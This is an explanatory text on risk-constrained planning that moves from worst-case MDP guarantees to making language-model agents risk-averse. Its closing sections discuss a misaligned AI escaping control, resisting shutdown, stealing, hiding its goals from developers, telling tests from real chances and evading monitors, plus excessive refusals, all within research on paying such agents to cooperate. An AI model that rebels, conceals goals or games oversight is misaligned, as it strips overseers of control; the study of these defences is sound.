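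After N steps, both the lost reward and the total violation are, with high probability, at most of order √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero as N grows. Earlier efficient methods for this general setting achieved only N^(2/3). For a million steps, √N is 1,000 and N^(2/3) is 10,000, before constants that depend on the problem. However, the method needs a lot of computation. The number of operations grows with N^(5/2), which is 10¹⁵ for a million steps even before multiplying by the size of the problem.

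If a constraint limits only an average, the agent can exceed the limit on some trips and compensate on others. That is acceptable for power consumption but not for a flight deadline.

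## Checking what the guarantee covers

A worst-case limit derived from a model holds on the road only if the model includes everything that can happen there. The limit doesn't depend on how probable each outcome is, but leaving a possible outcome out of the model can make the limit wrong.

### A closure that the model leaves out

Under an 80-minute limit, the best policy for the airport trip takes the motorway after a quick first leg and local roads after a slow one. This assumes that local roads always take 30 minutes. Suppose instead that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a closure that makes them take 90 minutes.

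If the model omits the closure, the planner returns the same policy as before and reports a worst case of 80 minutes. Half of all trips use local roads, so a trip takes 130 minutes with probability 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, and the company breaks its promise about once in 2,000 trips.

Even with the closure added to the model, no policy can guarantee 80 minutes. The total could now reach 130 minutes on local roads after a slow first leg, and 100 minutes on the motorway.

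| Chance of a closure in the model | Best worst case | Policies that meet 80 minutes | Policies that meet 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 minutes | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 minutes | None | Always the motorway |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 minutes | None | Always the motorway |

Raising the probability of a worst case from zero to one in a billion changes which routes the guarantee allows, but raising it further has no effect. If the company relaxes its limit to 100 minutes, the car has to take the motorway every time, whatever the utility function. One trip in twenty then takes 100 minutes, and the traveller misses the flight, which closes after 90. Using the more accurate model therefore raises the chance of a missed flight from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20.

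The closure belongs in the model, but an absolute limit is the wrong way to handle it. The earlier fallback rule, which minimises the probability of a breach, works well. With an 80-minute limit, it selects the original policy, which has a breach probability of 0.0005 and averages just over 57 minutes. The company can then promise that at most one trip in 1,000 will take longer than 80 minutes. It could also keep the absolute promise and explicitly exclude closures, as long as travellers can see the exclusion.

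### Delays with no upper bound

Many real delays have no natural maximum. Suppose a closure adds 10 minutes to the local roads, and after every 10 minutes there is an even chance that it lasts another 10. This adds only 0.02 minutes to the average, but a policy that uses local roads cannot guarantee any finite limit.

Designers usually deal with this by cutting off the distribution. If they ignore delays once the remaining probability is below one in a million, local roads take at most 130 minutes. Moving the cut-off to one in a billion raises that maximum to 230 minutes. This increases the worst case of always taking local roads from 170 to 270 minutes, although the choice of cut-off hardly affects anything else.

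After such a cut, "guarantee" means something weaker. If the model drops outcomes with a total probability of at most ε at each of n steps, the true promise is:

P(breach) ≤ nε

With 20 legs and ε of one in a million, up to one trip in 50,000 could break the limit, so a company that runs a million trips could expect up to about 20 breaches. The guarantee is therefore a chance constraint whose failure probability is hidden from the traveller inside the model. Heger's α-value criterion also ignores improbable outcomes, but its threshold is explicit.

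A bound is much more trustworthy if the agent can enforce it. The commuter from earlier doesn't have to assume the train will eventually come, because the plan is to leave the station after three delays and cycle. The guarantee still depends on a reliable maximum for the bicycle ride.

### Limits that hold against any behaviour

Beyond worst-case synthesis separates what can happen from how likely it is. Bruyère and colleagues describe the environment in two ways. A graph lists every move the environment could make, and a probabilistic model describes how it usually behaves. The agent needs a strategy with finite memory that satisfies two conditions:

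f(run) > μ for every run the environment could produce

E[f(run)] > ν under the probabilistic model

Here f is the value of a run, μ is the worst-case limit and ν is the required average. For costs, both inequalities reverse.

The graph can include moves to which the probabilistic model gives probability zero. Bruyère and colleagues allow this because a model of typical behaviour can't be expected to include everything a hostile environment might do. A designer with no estimate for the road closure could therefore list it in the graph without inventing a probability. The limit would then cover the closure, though the averages would leave it out. On the airport trip, this would again rule out the 80-minute promise, so the list of outcomes is still just as important.

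In one of their small examples, an agent has to reach a goal at a total cost below 8. It can go there directly at a cost of 5, or try a shortcut at a cost of 1. If it tries the shortcut, the environment adds another 1 to the cost and sends the agent either to the goal or back to the start, with equal probability.

Without a limit, the agent should keep trying the shortcut until it succeeds. Each attempt costs 2 and it needs two attempts on average, so the average cost is 4, but a run of failures could cost any amount. To apply the limit, the planner tracks the cost so far. After one failure the cost is 2, and going directly brings the total to 7, which is allowed. After two failures the cost would be 4, and going directly would bring the total to 9, which is over the limit, so a second attempt is unsafe. The best strategy within the limit is to try the shortcut once and go directly if that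 fails. It costs either 2 or 7, with an average of 4.5.

With a looser limit, the agent can make more attempts. If it can afford n failures, the average cost is:

4 + 1/2ⁿ

With ten attempts, the limit must be above 25, and the average falls to about 4.001. These strategies need memory because the agent has to count its attempts.

The two conditions can also fail separately, because a wrong probability can make the average worse without affecting the guarantee. If the shortcut really works only 10% of the time, trying it once gives an average total of 6.5, which is worse than going directly, but the total still never exceeds 7.

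Bruyère and colleagues studied this problem for both the total weight of the steps taken to reach a goal (the shortest path problem) and the long-run average weight per step (the mean payoff).

| Problem | Worst case alone | Average alone | Both together | Memory for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean payoff | NP ∩ coNP | P | NP ∩ coNP | Pseudo-polynomial |
| Shortest path | P | P | Pseudo-polynomial time, NP-hard | Pseudo-polynomial |

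P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is in NP ∩ coNP if both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. "Pseudo-polynomial" means that the time or memory grows with the numerical size of the limit and costs, not just their number of digits. A strategy needs no memory if it addresses only the worst case or only the average.

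For mean payoff, adding a requirement on the average to the worst-case guarantee leaves the problem in the same complexity class. The guarantee can also barely lower the average the agent can achieve. In one example, the agent can get as close as it likes to the best possible average of 2 per step while keeping the long-run payoff above zero in every run.

Shortest paths are harder because the planner has to track the length of the path so far. The hardness proof uses the problem of deciding whether, given items of different sizes, at least K subsets have a total size below some bound. The environment picks a subset at random, and the agent may take a shorter but riskier route only if the subset is small enough. The number of small subsets can then be worked out from the best achievable average. Bruyère and colleagues note that this link to counting means the shortest-path problem probably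 isn't in NP.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

A robust MDP addresses a different weakness, which is that the probabilities themselves may be wrong. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of plausible ones, such as those within the confidence intervals around observed frequencies. The planner then solves:

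maximise over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of E[w | π, P]

A robust planner uses the worst plausible probabilities, but it still averages the total reward over possible outcomes. Suppose a developer has watched 100 motorway trips and seen 10 jams. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of a jam is about 0.05 to 0.18. At 0.18, the motorway takes about 27 minutes on average, so the planner still chooses it over 30 minutes on local roads. With only 20 trips and 2 jams, the interval is about 0.01 to 0.32. The motorway could then average nearly 33 minutes, so the planner switches to local roads.

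This is a sensible response to scarce data, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a single trip. With the larger sample, the robust planner always takes the motorway, and up to 9% of trips take 100 minutes. Max–min planning would depend only on those 100-minute trips, so the confidence interval wouldn't affect it.

The calculation resembles ordinary backward planning, with one extra step for every action in every state. A planner with an interval for each probability first gives every outcome its lowest allowed probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst outcome, until the total is one (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

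The shortcut works only if the worst-case probabilities can be chosen separately for each state and action, a condition called rectangularity. Without it, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

Rectangularity can also make a planner too pessimistic. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random. A policy that remembers its first result picks the good action from then on, which raises the guaranteed average return from 2.4 to 4.3 when the discount factor is 0.9. If the planner treats the two actions separately, it has to allow for both being bad, and the guaranteed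 return is zero.

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the unknown probabilities as random and find that, under fairly mild conditions, only three attitudes to that uncertainty allow ordinary backward planning: planning for the worst model, the best model, or the average over models. A designer who wants something in between, such as the average over the worst tenth of models, needs another method, for example a larger state.

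### Robust planners can miss the same outcomes

Many robust planners can't allow for the road closure. Suilen and colleagues note that researchers often require every model in the uncertainty set to have the same possible transitions, because this keeps the calculation tractable. In *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), for instance, a state with probability zero in the original model keeps probability zero in every alternative model.

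*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) offers a partial solution. If every transition is either impossible or has a probability above a known minimum, the planner can solve a separate problem for each possible list of outcomes. But the number of lists can be exponential, and every outcome still has to appear on at least one of them.

The choice of distance also affects which outcomes the guarantee covers. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, consider three ways to measure the distance between the true and estimated probabilities. Total variation adds up the differences, so it can allow some probability to move to an outcome that the estimate put at zero. Chi-squared distance and KL divergence exclude such an outcome because they divide by the estimated probability and become infinite if the outcome has any chance of occurring.

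Even when the planner considers a possible road closure, the closure has little effect on a robust average. If the planner allows a 1% chance of a closure on local roads, the average travel time on those roads rises from 30 to 30.6 minutes. The same closure makes it impossible to guarantee a trip within 80 minutes. Making a plan robust to errors in the probabilities therefore doesn't replace checking which outcomes the planner considers.

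### Robust limits and uncertain utilities

Ganguly and Ghosh add a constraint to the robust problem. Their agent maximises its average reward under the worst plausible probabilities, but a second quantity, such as time spent in safe states, must reach a required average under all plausible probabilities.

They show that the agent needs memory here even with a rectangular uncertainty set. In their example, chance first gives the agent either one unit of reward or one unit of safety. The agent then chooses which of the two to receive next, and it needs one unit of safety on average. If it remembers the first step, it can always choose whichever it lacks, and it ends every run with one of each. (The printed proof swaps the two choices.)

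Memory is valuable here because the agent doesn't know the exact chance of receiving reward first. Suppose an agent without memory knows only that this chance is between 0.4 and 0.6. To guarantee enough safety, it must choose safety 60% of the time, which lowers its guaranteed average reward to 0.8. If it knew the chance was 0.5, it could choose reward and safety half the time each and average one unit of each.

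Ganguly and Ghosh therefore include the remaining budget in the state, as the exact planners do. Their learning method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to bring both the lost reward and the violation below ε, so halving ε quadruples the samples needed. The limit still applies only to an average, so any single run can exceed it.

The utility function can also be uncertain. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the transition probabilities fixed and plans for the worst utility function in a stated set. For the airport trip, a designer might know only that the traveller's λ is between 0.04 and 0.06. At 0.06, the motorway is as bad as a trip that always takes 31.6 minutes, so a plan for the worst λ in this range uses local roads.

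"Utility" has a broader meaning in this framework than in most of the planning literature. It is a function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, and these frequencies may not show how events combine within a single run. For example, one policy takes the motorway only after a quick first leg, and another takes it only after a slow one. Both use the motorway in half of all trips, so their frequencies are identical if the state is just "at the junction". But their worst cases are 80 and 100 minutes. A utility of this kind can distinguish the two policies only if the designer includes the accumulated time in the state.

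Liu and colleagues prove that their general algorithms approach a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no first-order improvement. A policy at such a point may still be far from the best one, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a learned policy is safe for every utility function in the set.

### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent may also be unsure what state it is in. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2016) extends worst-case limits to this case, using partially observable MDPs (POMDPs). Its example is a robot that mines ore of an unknown type, which is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 otherwise. The reward for success is 100, halved for each step the robot takes.

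A specialised mining mode works immediately on the right type and fails catastrophically on the wrong one. A safe mode works with probability 0.6 on either type, and the robot can repeat it. A sensor identifies the type, but using it takes one step.

| Policy | Average payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 mode immediately | 45 | 0 |
| Safe mode until it works | 37.5 | 0, as the limit of endless failures |
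| Safe mode up to twice, then the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| Sensor first | 25 | 25 |

With a required payoff of at least 5, the third policy is best. The robot's beliefs about the ore are the same after one failure as after two, because the safe mode works equally well on both types. But the robot should act differently in these two cases, so it has to track how much payoff it still needs as well as what it believes.

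Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the best worst-case value depends only on the set of states the robot could be in, not on their probabilities. Their planner calculates these values beforehand and rejects any action that could make the required payoff unreachable. The guarantee holds even if the planner estimates the probabilities badly, provided the set of possible states is complete. A third type of ore that the set doesn't account for would break the guarantee. A follow-up, *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), replaces the strict guarantee with a limit on the probability of falling short.

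### A review procedure

A reviewer should start by recomputing the worst case without the planner's code. The policy is already fixed, so there is nothing to optimise. If D(s, t) is the longest possible total from state s after t minutes, then:

D(s, t) = max of D(s′, t + c) over every s′ with P(s′ | s, π(s, t)) > 0

Here c is the time the step takes, and D equals t at the airport. For the 80-minute policy, D is 80 at the junction after a quick first leg and 70 after a slow one, so D is 80 at home. The calculation only checks whether each probability is zero. It should use the original step times, because a planner that rounds them down can return a policy that exceeds the limit. The reviewer also needs the original list of transitions, in case the software dropped very unlikely ones to save memory.

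This check catches errors in the planning but not in the model, so the reviewer next writes down, for each action, what outcomes the model excludes, how often they would happen, and how bad they would be. For local roads, the entry would be a closure that happens on about 1 trip in 2,000 under this policy and brings the total time to 130 minutes. For a company running 1,000 trips a day, this closure would break the guarantee about once every two days.

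People who know the roads should help with the list, because a reviewer working only from the model will tend to repeat its omissions. The reviewer can then add the excluded outcomes back to the model one at a time. If one makes the limit infeasible, as the closure does, the company has to choose between an explicit exception and a chance constraint.

The limit also needs testing. When Chatterjee and colleagues varied the required payoff on a rock-sampling task, the average payoff stayed at about 15.7 for requirements from 0 to 6 but dropped to 11.3 above 6.5. Someone who required 7 without testing lower values would have unknowingly given up more than a quarter of the average payoff for a slightly stronger guarantee.

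Once the agent is in use, a separate monitor should track the accumulated total and check each action before the agent takes it. On the airport trip, the monitor allows the motorway only if the first leg took at most 20 minutes, and local roads only if it took at most 50. If the first leg took 22 minutes, the monitor blocks the motorway because the trip could take 82 minutes. It should also record the 22-minute reading, since the model includes only 20 or 40 minutes as possible times for the first leg. Any event the model rules out is evidence that its list of outcomes is incomplete, even if the trip ends on time.

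A monitor can't undo a closure once the car is stuck in it, so the agent also needs a fallback. Bruyère and colleagues build one into their strategies for mean payoff. If the environment makes a move that had probability zero, the agent stops trying to improve its average and follows a strategy that secures the worst case. This doesn't lower the expected payoff, because the switch never happens under the probabilistic model.

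The fallback always works because the graph includes the surprising move, and the planner has checked in advance that a safe strategy remains. The guarantee doesn't cover events missing from the graph, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether the agent should respond to them by minimising the chance of a breach, minimising its size, or handing the decision to a person. The agent should switch to that response as soon as it can no longer guarantee the limit, not after the limit has passed. For example, if the car meets a closure 40 minutes into the trip, switching then leaves the traveller 50 minutes to call the airline.

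## Giving language-model agents a chosen attitude to risk

Unlike the planners described so far, an agent built on a large language model has no explicit utility function. It produces text, including decisions to buy, book or send something, and its attitude to risk is a by-product of its training. A designer who wants a particular attitude has to measure the existing one, change it, and check that the change holds in situations the training didn't cover.

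### Measuring the attitude a model already has

Economists' methods for studying people also work on language models. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six open models a 13-question survey from personal finance. In one question, the model chooses among $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. All six scored as having average risk tolerance.

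A survey score is too coarse to predict particular choices, so the researchers also had each model choose between thousands of possible pairs of random lotteries and fitted utility functions to the results. The fit assumes that a model picks the risky option R over the safe option S with probability:

P(R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [EU(R) − EU(S)]))

EU is expected utility, and β measures how reliably the model picks the option with the higher EU. At β = 0 the model chooses at random. The researchers tried exponential, power, quadratic and several other forms, then checked how often the best one predicted the model's choices on new pairs.

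| Model | Choices predicted by the best utility function |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60% |

The two models at the top have had extra training to follow instructions. The one at the bottom is a reasoning model, and a utility function predicts its choices only slightly better than chance, so a fitted value of λ would hardly describe its behaviour. Wang and colleagues warn that earlier studies often interpreted fitted parameters without checking how well the utility function predicted choices. The best-fitting functions were also often not concave, so even the predictable models weren't simply risk-averse.

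All six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to current agents. The difference between kinds of model may last longer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik) compared 20 models with human participants and also reports a contrast between reasoning and conversational models.

### Instructions and fine-tuning

The easiest way to change a model's attitude to risk is to describe the desired one in the prompt. On the finance survey, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 26 with a neutral prompt, 42 with an aggressive one and 15 with a cautious one. Instructions can shift a model's attitude in the intended direction, at least on simple questions. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues asked models to choose on behalf of people with given characteristics. The models' choices were reasonable in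 simple situations but worse in complex ones.

Getting a model to match a numerical target is harder. Wang and colleagues gave models up to 40 sample choices from each of several target utility functions in the prompt, but adding more examples didn't bring the models' choices any closer to the target.

Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour one answer over another. With an exponential target of λ = 2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the target choice 68% of the time after SFT and 91% after DPO. A perfect score wasn't possible because the target choices included some randomness. Across all models and targets, the rate after DPO ranged from 85% to 98%.

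These tests used lotteries much like the training ones. With four options instead of two, the DPO models scored between 71% and 94%. Training on money lotteries changed the models' questionnaire answers about finance most and had little effect on those about health, ethics or recreation. An agent trained this way to plan trips might become careful about fares but still allow too little time to get to the airport.

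Prompting may have failed partly because of how the prompts were written. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote long prompts that state an exponential utility function and tell the model to work out each option's expected utility before answering. With good versions of this prompt, four newer models made the target choice about 85–88% of the time. But the effect requires the prompt, and an agent may run without it.

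Another option is *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (2025) derives such a vector from the model's own risky choices, and reports that it gives more control over the model's behaviour than vectors found by two other methods.

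### One model with an adjustable level of caution

A fixed attitude to risk won't suit every user, and training a separate model for each attitude is expensive. Researchers have worked on this problem for models that may produce harmful text, where the uncertain outcome is the response itself.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, maximises the average score that a separate reward model gives to the responses. Good responses can then make up for a few terrible ones. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the average with a measure that concentrates on the worst responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, went on to train one model for a whole range of risk levels:

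maximise the average, over prompts x and risk levels δ, of CVaR(G(x, Y)) at level δ

Y is a random response to the prompt. G is its reward, minus a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Higher G is better, so CVaR here means the average G over the lowest-scoring fraction δ of responses. The user chooses δ when using the model, and a small extra network converts it into a blend of five sets of adjustments to the model's weights. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters.

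The researchers trained the model at δ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the values in between. The table shows results for a very small model, Pythia-70M, on a test of harmful responses. Each score is the average over the worst fifth of responses, and a higher score means safer responses.

| Version of the model | Score at δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Original | −2.83 |
| Original, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 |
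| Trained only for δ = 0.9 | 5.57 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 |
| Trained only for δ = 0.2 | 8.58 |

The adjustable version does almost as well as one trained for this level, and far better than prompting. Training for nearly the whole range of responses, at δ = 0.9, leaves the worst fifth much less safe. The scores come from the same kind of automatic rating that guided the training, so the model may simply have learned to get high ratings. A different language model used as a judge gave a broadly similar ranking, but no people rated the responses.

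None of this gives an agent an attitude to the risk of losing money or time. A model that always recommends the motorway, in harmless words, would need no correction at any δ. To make the model cautious about missed flights, G would have to measure how the trip turned out. CVaR also allows rare failures. At δ = 0.1, training may accept one disastrous response in 1,000 in exchange for small improvements in other responses.

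### Risk aversion in case an agent's goals are wrong

So far the purpose has been to match a user's or developer's existing attitude to risk. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill give a different reason to make agents risk-averse. Future AI systems might be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such a system might try to escape human control to keep its developers from modifying it or shutting it down. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying it to cooperate, so that it has something to lose, and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to some vetting.

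A risk-neutral system would be too expensive to pay. If it had a 50% chance of seizing all the resources in the universe, a fully trusted offer would have to exceed half of them. A risk-averse system might settle for very little. Their main example is the exponential utility function with λ = 0.01 per dollar:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

This function never rises above 1, so a 50% chance of unlimited wealth is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, and that a failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves it with nothing. It prefers to cooperate if:

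0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5, which means x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ $393

Forethought rounds this up to $394. More generally, let p be the agent's estimate of the chance of payment and q its estimate of the chance that a rebellion succeeds. The smallest sufficient payment is:

x = (1/λ) × ln( p / (p − q) ), if p > q

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | $81 |
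| 0.60 | 0.50 | $179 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | $393 |
| 0.501 | 0.50 | $622 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | No amount is enough |

The proposal works only if p > q, where p is the agent's own estimate of the chance that it will be paid and q is its estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed. When p > q, a modest payment is enough, even if the two chances are close. Otherwise, no payment is large enough. A company that always pays therefore gains nothing if it can't convince the agent that it will pay.

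The $394 is the present value of all future payments, equivalent to about 10 cents a day for an agent that discounts the future at 10% a year. A company could pay a hundred times as much to allow for mistakes about the agent's attitude or beliefs. It would also have to pay each running copy of a model separately, because one copy may be indifferent to what the others receive.

The same arithmetic makes it harder for outsiders to bribe the agent. It would prefer a developer's offer of $394 with a 51% chance of payment to an outsider's offer of the whole universe, if it thought the outsider had only a 50% chance of delivering.

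### Why the proposal uses exponential utility

An agent with exponential utility makes the same choices however much it owns, so saving its wages for years doesn't make it more willing to take risks. This also makes training easier, because a trainer can tell whether the agent chose correctly from the gamble alone. With power utility, the trainer would also need to know the agent's savings, its expected future pay, and whether it counts the wealth of other copies as its own.

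The exponential form also withstands the argument from repetition that Thoma applied to the hundred rescues. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.01 can have $40 for certain or a coin flip for $100 or nothing. The flip has a certainty equivalent of about $38, so the agent takes the $40. For independent gambles the exponential terms multiply, so the certainty equivalents add. A hundred flips are therefore worth about $3,800 to the agent, and it prefers a hundred certain payments totaling $4,000, even though the flips pay $5,000 on average and have about a 97% chance of paying more than $4,000.

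Many risk-averse agents would accept the hundred flips, and a thousand copies of such an agent might each conclude that they should all gamble. An agent with exponential utility never has this reason to abandon its caution. It also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it has no inconsistent preferences for anyone to exploit. Forethought concludes that a clever agent is unlikely to reason its way out of this attitude, but agrees that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise.

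An agent that turns down a 97% chance of doing better would manage a client's money poorly. The proposal therefore applies risk aversion only to resources the agent itself controls, and lets it follow the client's attitude to risk when managing the client's resources.

Rewarding an agent with points that the developer controls would cost less than paying it money. But an agent that is risk-averse about points could be risk-neutral about its real goal, and so might still want to rebel. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, and Thornley and MacAskill plausibly conjecture that an agent trained to be risk-averse about them would have to become risk-averse about whatever it wants to use them for. Otherwise, training would have to make the agent irrational or badly mistaken about what money can do, which would hurt its performance on other tasks.

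### Too little and too much

λ doesn't have to be exact. At λ = 0.000001, an agent is almost risk-neutral about $1,000, but about $3.9 million is enough to outweigh a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. That is roughly $1,000 a day, which could be cheap for a very capable worker.

Too much risk aversion leads to a different kind of misbehaviour. Suppose the agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. At λ = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing only 0.09. Once λ exceeds about 0.072, stealing has the higher expected utility, because the agent then cares more about the chance of getting something than about the amount.

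A larger wage would hardly help with such an agent, since it already values $394 almost as much as any larger sum. Making the agent more confident of being paid would help. If it put the chance of payment at 95%, it would refuse to steal the $10 for any λ up to about 0.32.

### Objections to the proposal

An obvious worry is that a timid agent will be less useful. Forethought answers that employers already get risk-averse people to take sensible risks, for example by paying hedge fund traders bonuses. For exponential utility, a suitable payment rule is easy to derive. If the agent's work earns a score s between 0 and 1, pay it:

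100 × ln( 1 / (1 − s) ) dollars

Substituting this into the utility function gives a utility of exactly s. The agent then does best by maximising the average score, as a risk-neutral worker would. It earns about $69 for a score of 0.5 and $461 for 0.99. (A perfect score would cost an infinite amount, so the scale has to stop short of 1.)

Paying an agent for good work requires someone to judge the work, which is hard for AI safety research. A misaligned agent could submit a plan that looks sound but would help it rebel later. The developer can promise to pay once it is able to evaluate the work. At a 10% annual discount rate, a five-year delay raises the payment from $394 to about $633. Random audits also help, though they deter a risk-averse agent more than a risk-neutral one, which would accept almost any chance of getting caught for a chance at takeover.

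Refusals are a more serious threat to usefulness. Exponential utility falls very steeply for losses, so an agent might disobey any instruction that slightly raises the chance of something it regards as a catastrophe. Forethought replies that wages let the agent soften a catastrophe even where it can't prevent one. If m is the chance that it could still receive and spend its pay in that case, it will accept an increase in the risk of catastrophe by a factor of up to:

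1 / (1 − m)

For m = 0.9 the factor is 10, and for m = 0.999 it is 1,000. An instruction can easily exceed both by raising a one-in-a-billion risk to one in 100,000, a factor of 10,000. Thornley and MacAskill concede that the problem isn't fully solved, and advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare without constraints.

Risk-averse agents could also give developers less warning that their goals are wrong. A reckless agent with the wrong goals might act on them early, fail, and alert its developers. A cautious one would collect its wages and show no sign of a problem, though its goals would still be wrong. The proposal's partial answer is to pay agents for disclosing what they want and then watch what they buy. But a developer who learns that an agent is misaligned will probably stop using it, so the reward for disclosure has to be worth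 more than the wages the agent would have earned by keeping quiet.

The proposal gives no protection against an agent that is nearly certain to win, since q is then close to 1. It accepts this limit and relies on earlier, weaker agents, including the same agent at an earlier stage of training. These agents can't rule out that an apparent opportunity is a test, or that monitors will catch them. People could pay them to help make their successors safe. This only gives developers more time, and the value of that time depends on how well they use it.

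Trust is probably the weakest point in practice. Developers control nearly everything a model reads, and they and their users often make offers they don't intend to honour. Suggested remedies include a channel that never carries fake offers, legally binding trusts and a long record of small payments. Promises of small sums are more credible because the developer loses little by paying.

### From small gambles to enormous ones

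All this assumes that training can make an agent risk-averse when the stakes are highest. Nobody can safely train on real opportunities to seize power, so risk aversion learned from small gambles has to carry over to them. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test this. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes choices and then had it choose between a safe "cooperate" option and gambles with astronomically large prizes.

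| Training method | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering | 39% |
| DPO | 52% |
| SFT | About 70% |
| Tie training | About 70% |

Tie training is supervised fine-tuning in which some questions have two or more equally good answers. The increase from 2% to 70% is impressive because the prizes in the test were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training. Four other models from three families showed similar effects.

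A rate of 70% is still far too low for a safeguard. If an agent had ten separate opportunities to rebel and a 30% chance of doing so at each, the probability that it would rebel at least once would be about 97%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results aren't consistent enough to rely on. They also fine-tuned a model to rate answers, and it preferred properly risk-averse reasoning to the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons, which suggests that recognising the right reasoning is much easier than acting on it.

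SFT beat DPO here, whereas DPO did better in the lottery experiments by Wang and colleagues. The studies differ in several ways, including that Wang and colleagues tested models on lotteries like those in training. The method that most accurately produces a target attitude to risk may not be the one that best preserves it when the stakes change.

### Training a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach the attitude without showing the model any lotteries. They wrote a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as a declaration that the model is risk-averse about its own resources, together with the exponential formula at λ = 0.01. (Thornley is a co-author of this study and of the previous one, so neither is an independent test of his proposal.)

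The training uses two versions of one model. The student answers 960 everyday questions about uncertain decisions, for example whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid one. The teacher is the same model with the constitution in its prompt. For each token, or piece of a word, in the student's answer, the method calculates:

ln P(token | student) − ln P(token | teacher)

Training lowers the average of this difference, so the student gradually learns to answer as if the constitution were in its own prompt. The researchers tried 12 constitutions on each of four models. They compared the results with those of SFT, tie training and DPO, which all trained directly on small gambles in the benchmark's format.

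The table shows how often each model cooperated, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last column gives the most successful of the three other methods for each model.

| Model | Untrained | Constitution in the prompt | Best character training | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 69% (SFT) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 43% (DPO) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 66% (SFT) |
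| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 89% (tie training) |

All four models could play the cautious character when the prompt described it, but only the two Gemma models learned it through training. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, while the Qwen models soon levelled off. The character-training figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever of the 12 constitutions scored best on the test itself. On Gemma-4-31B, the worst constitution scored only 45%.

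Wording explains much of that spread. Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control, I...") on all four models. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

The results reversed when the researchers changed the form of the question, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer document, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or requiring a tool call. The best character-trained Qwen models then chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46–57% for the other methods. On the Gemma models, the other methods did as well or better. No method was best across both kinds of test, so developers can't rely on a single benchmark to choose one.

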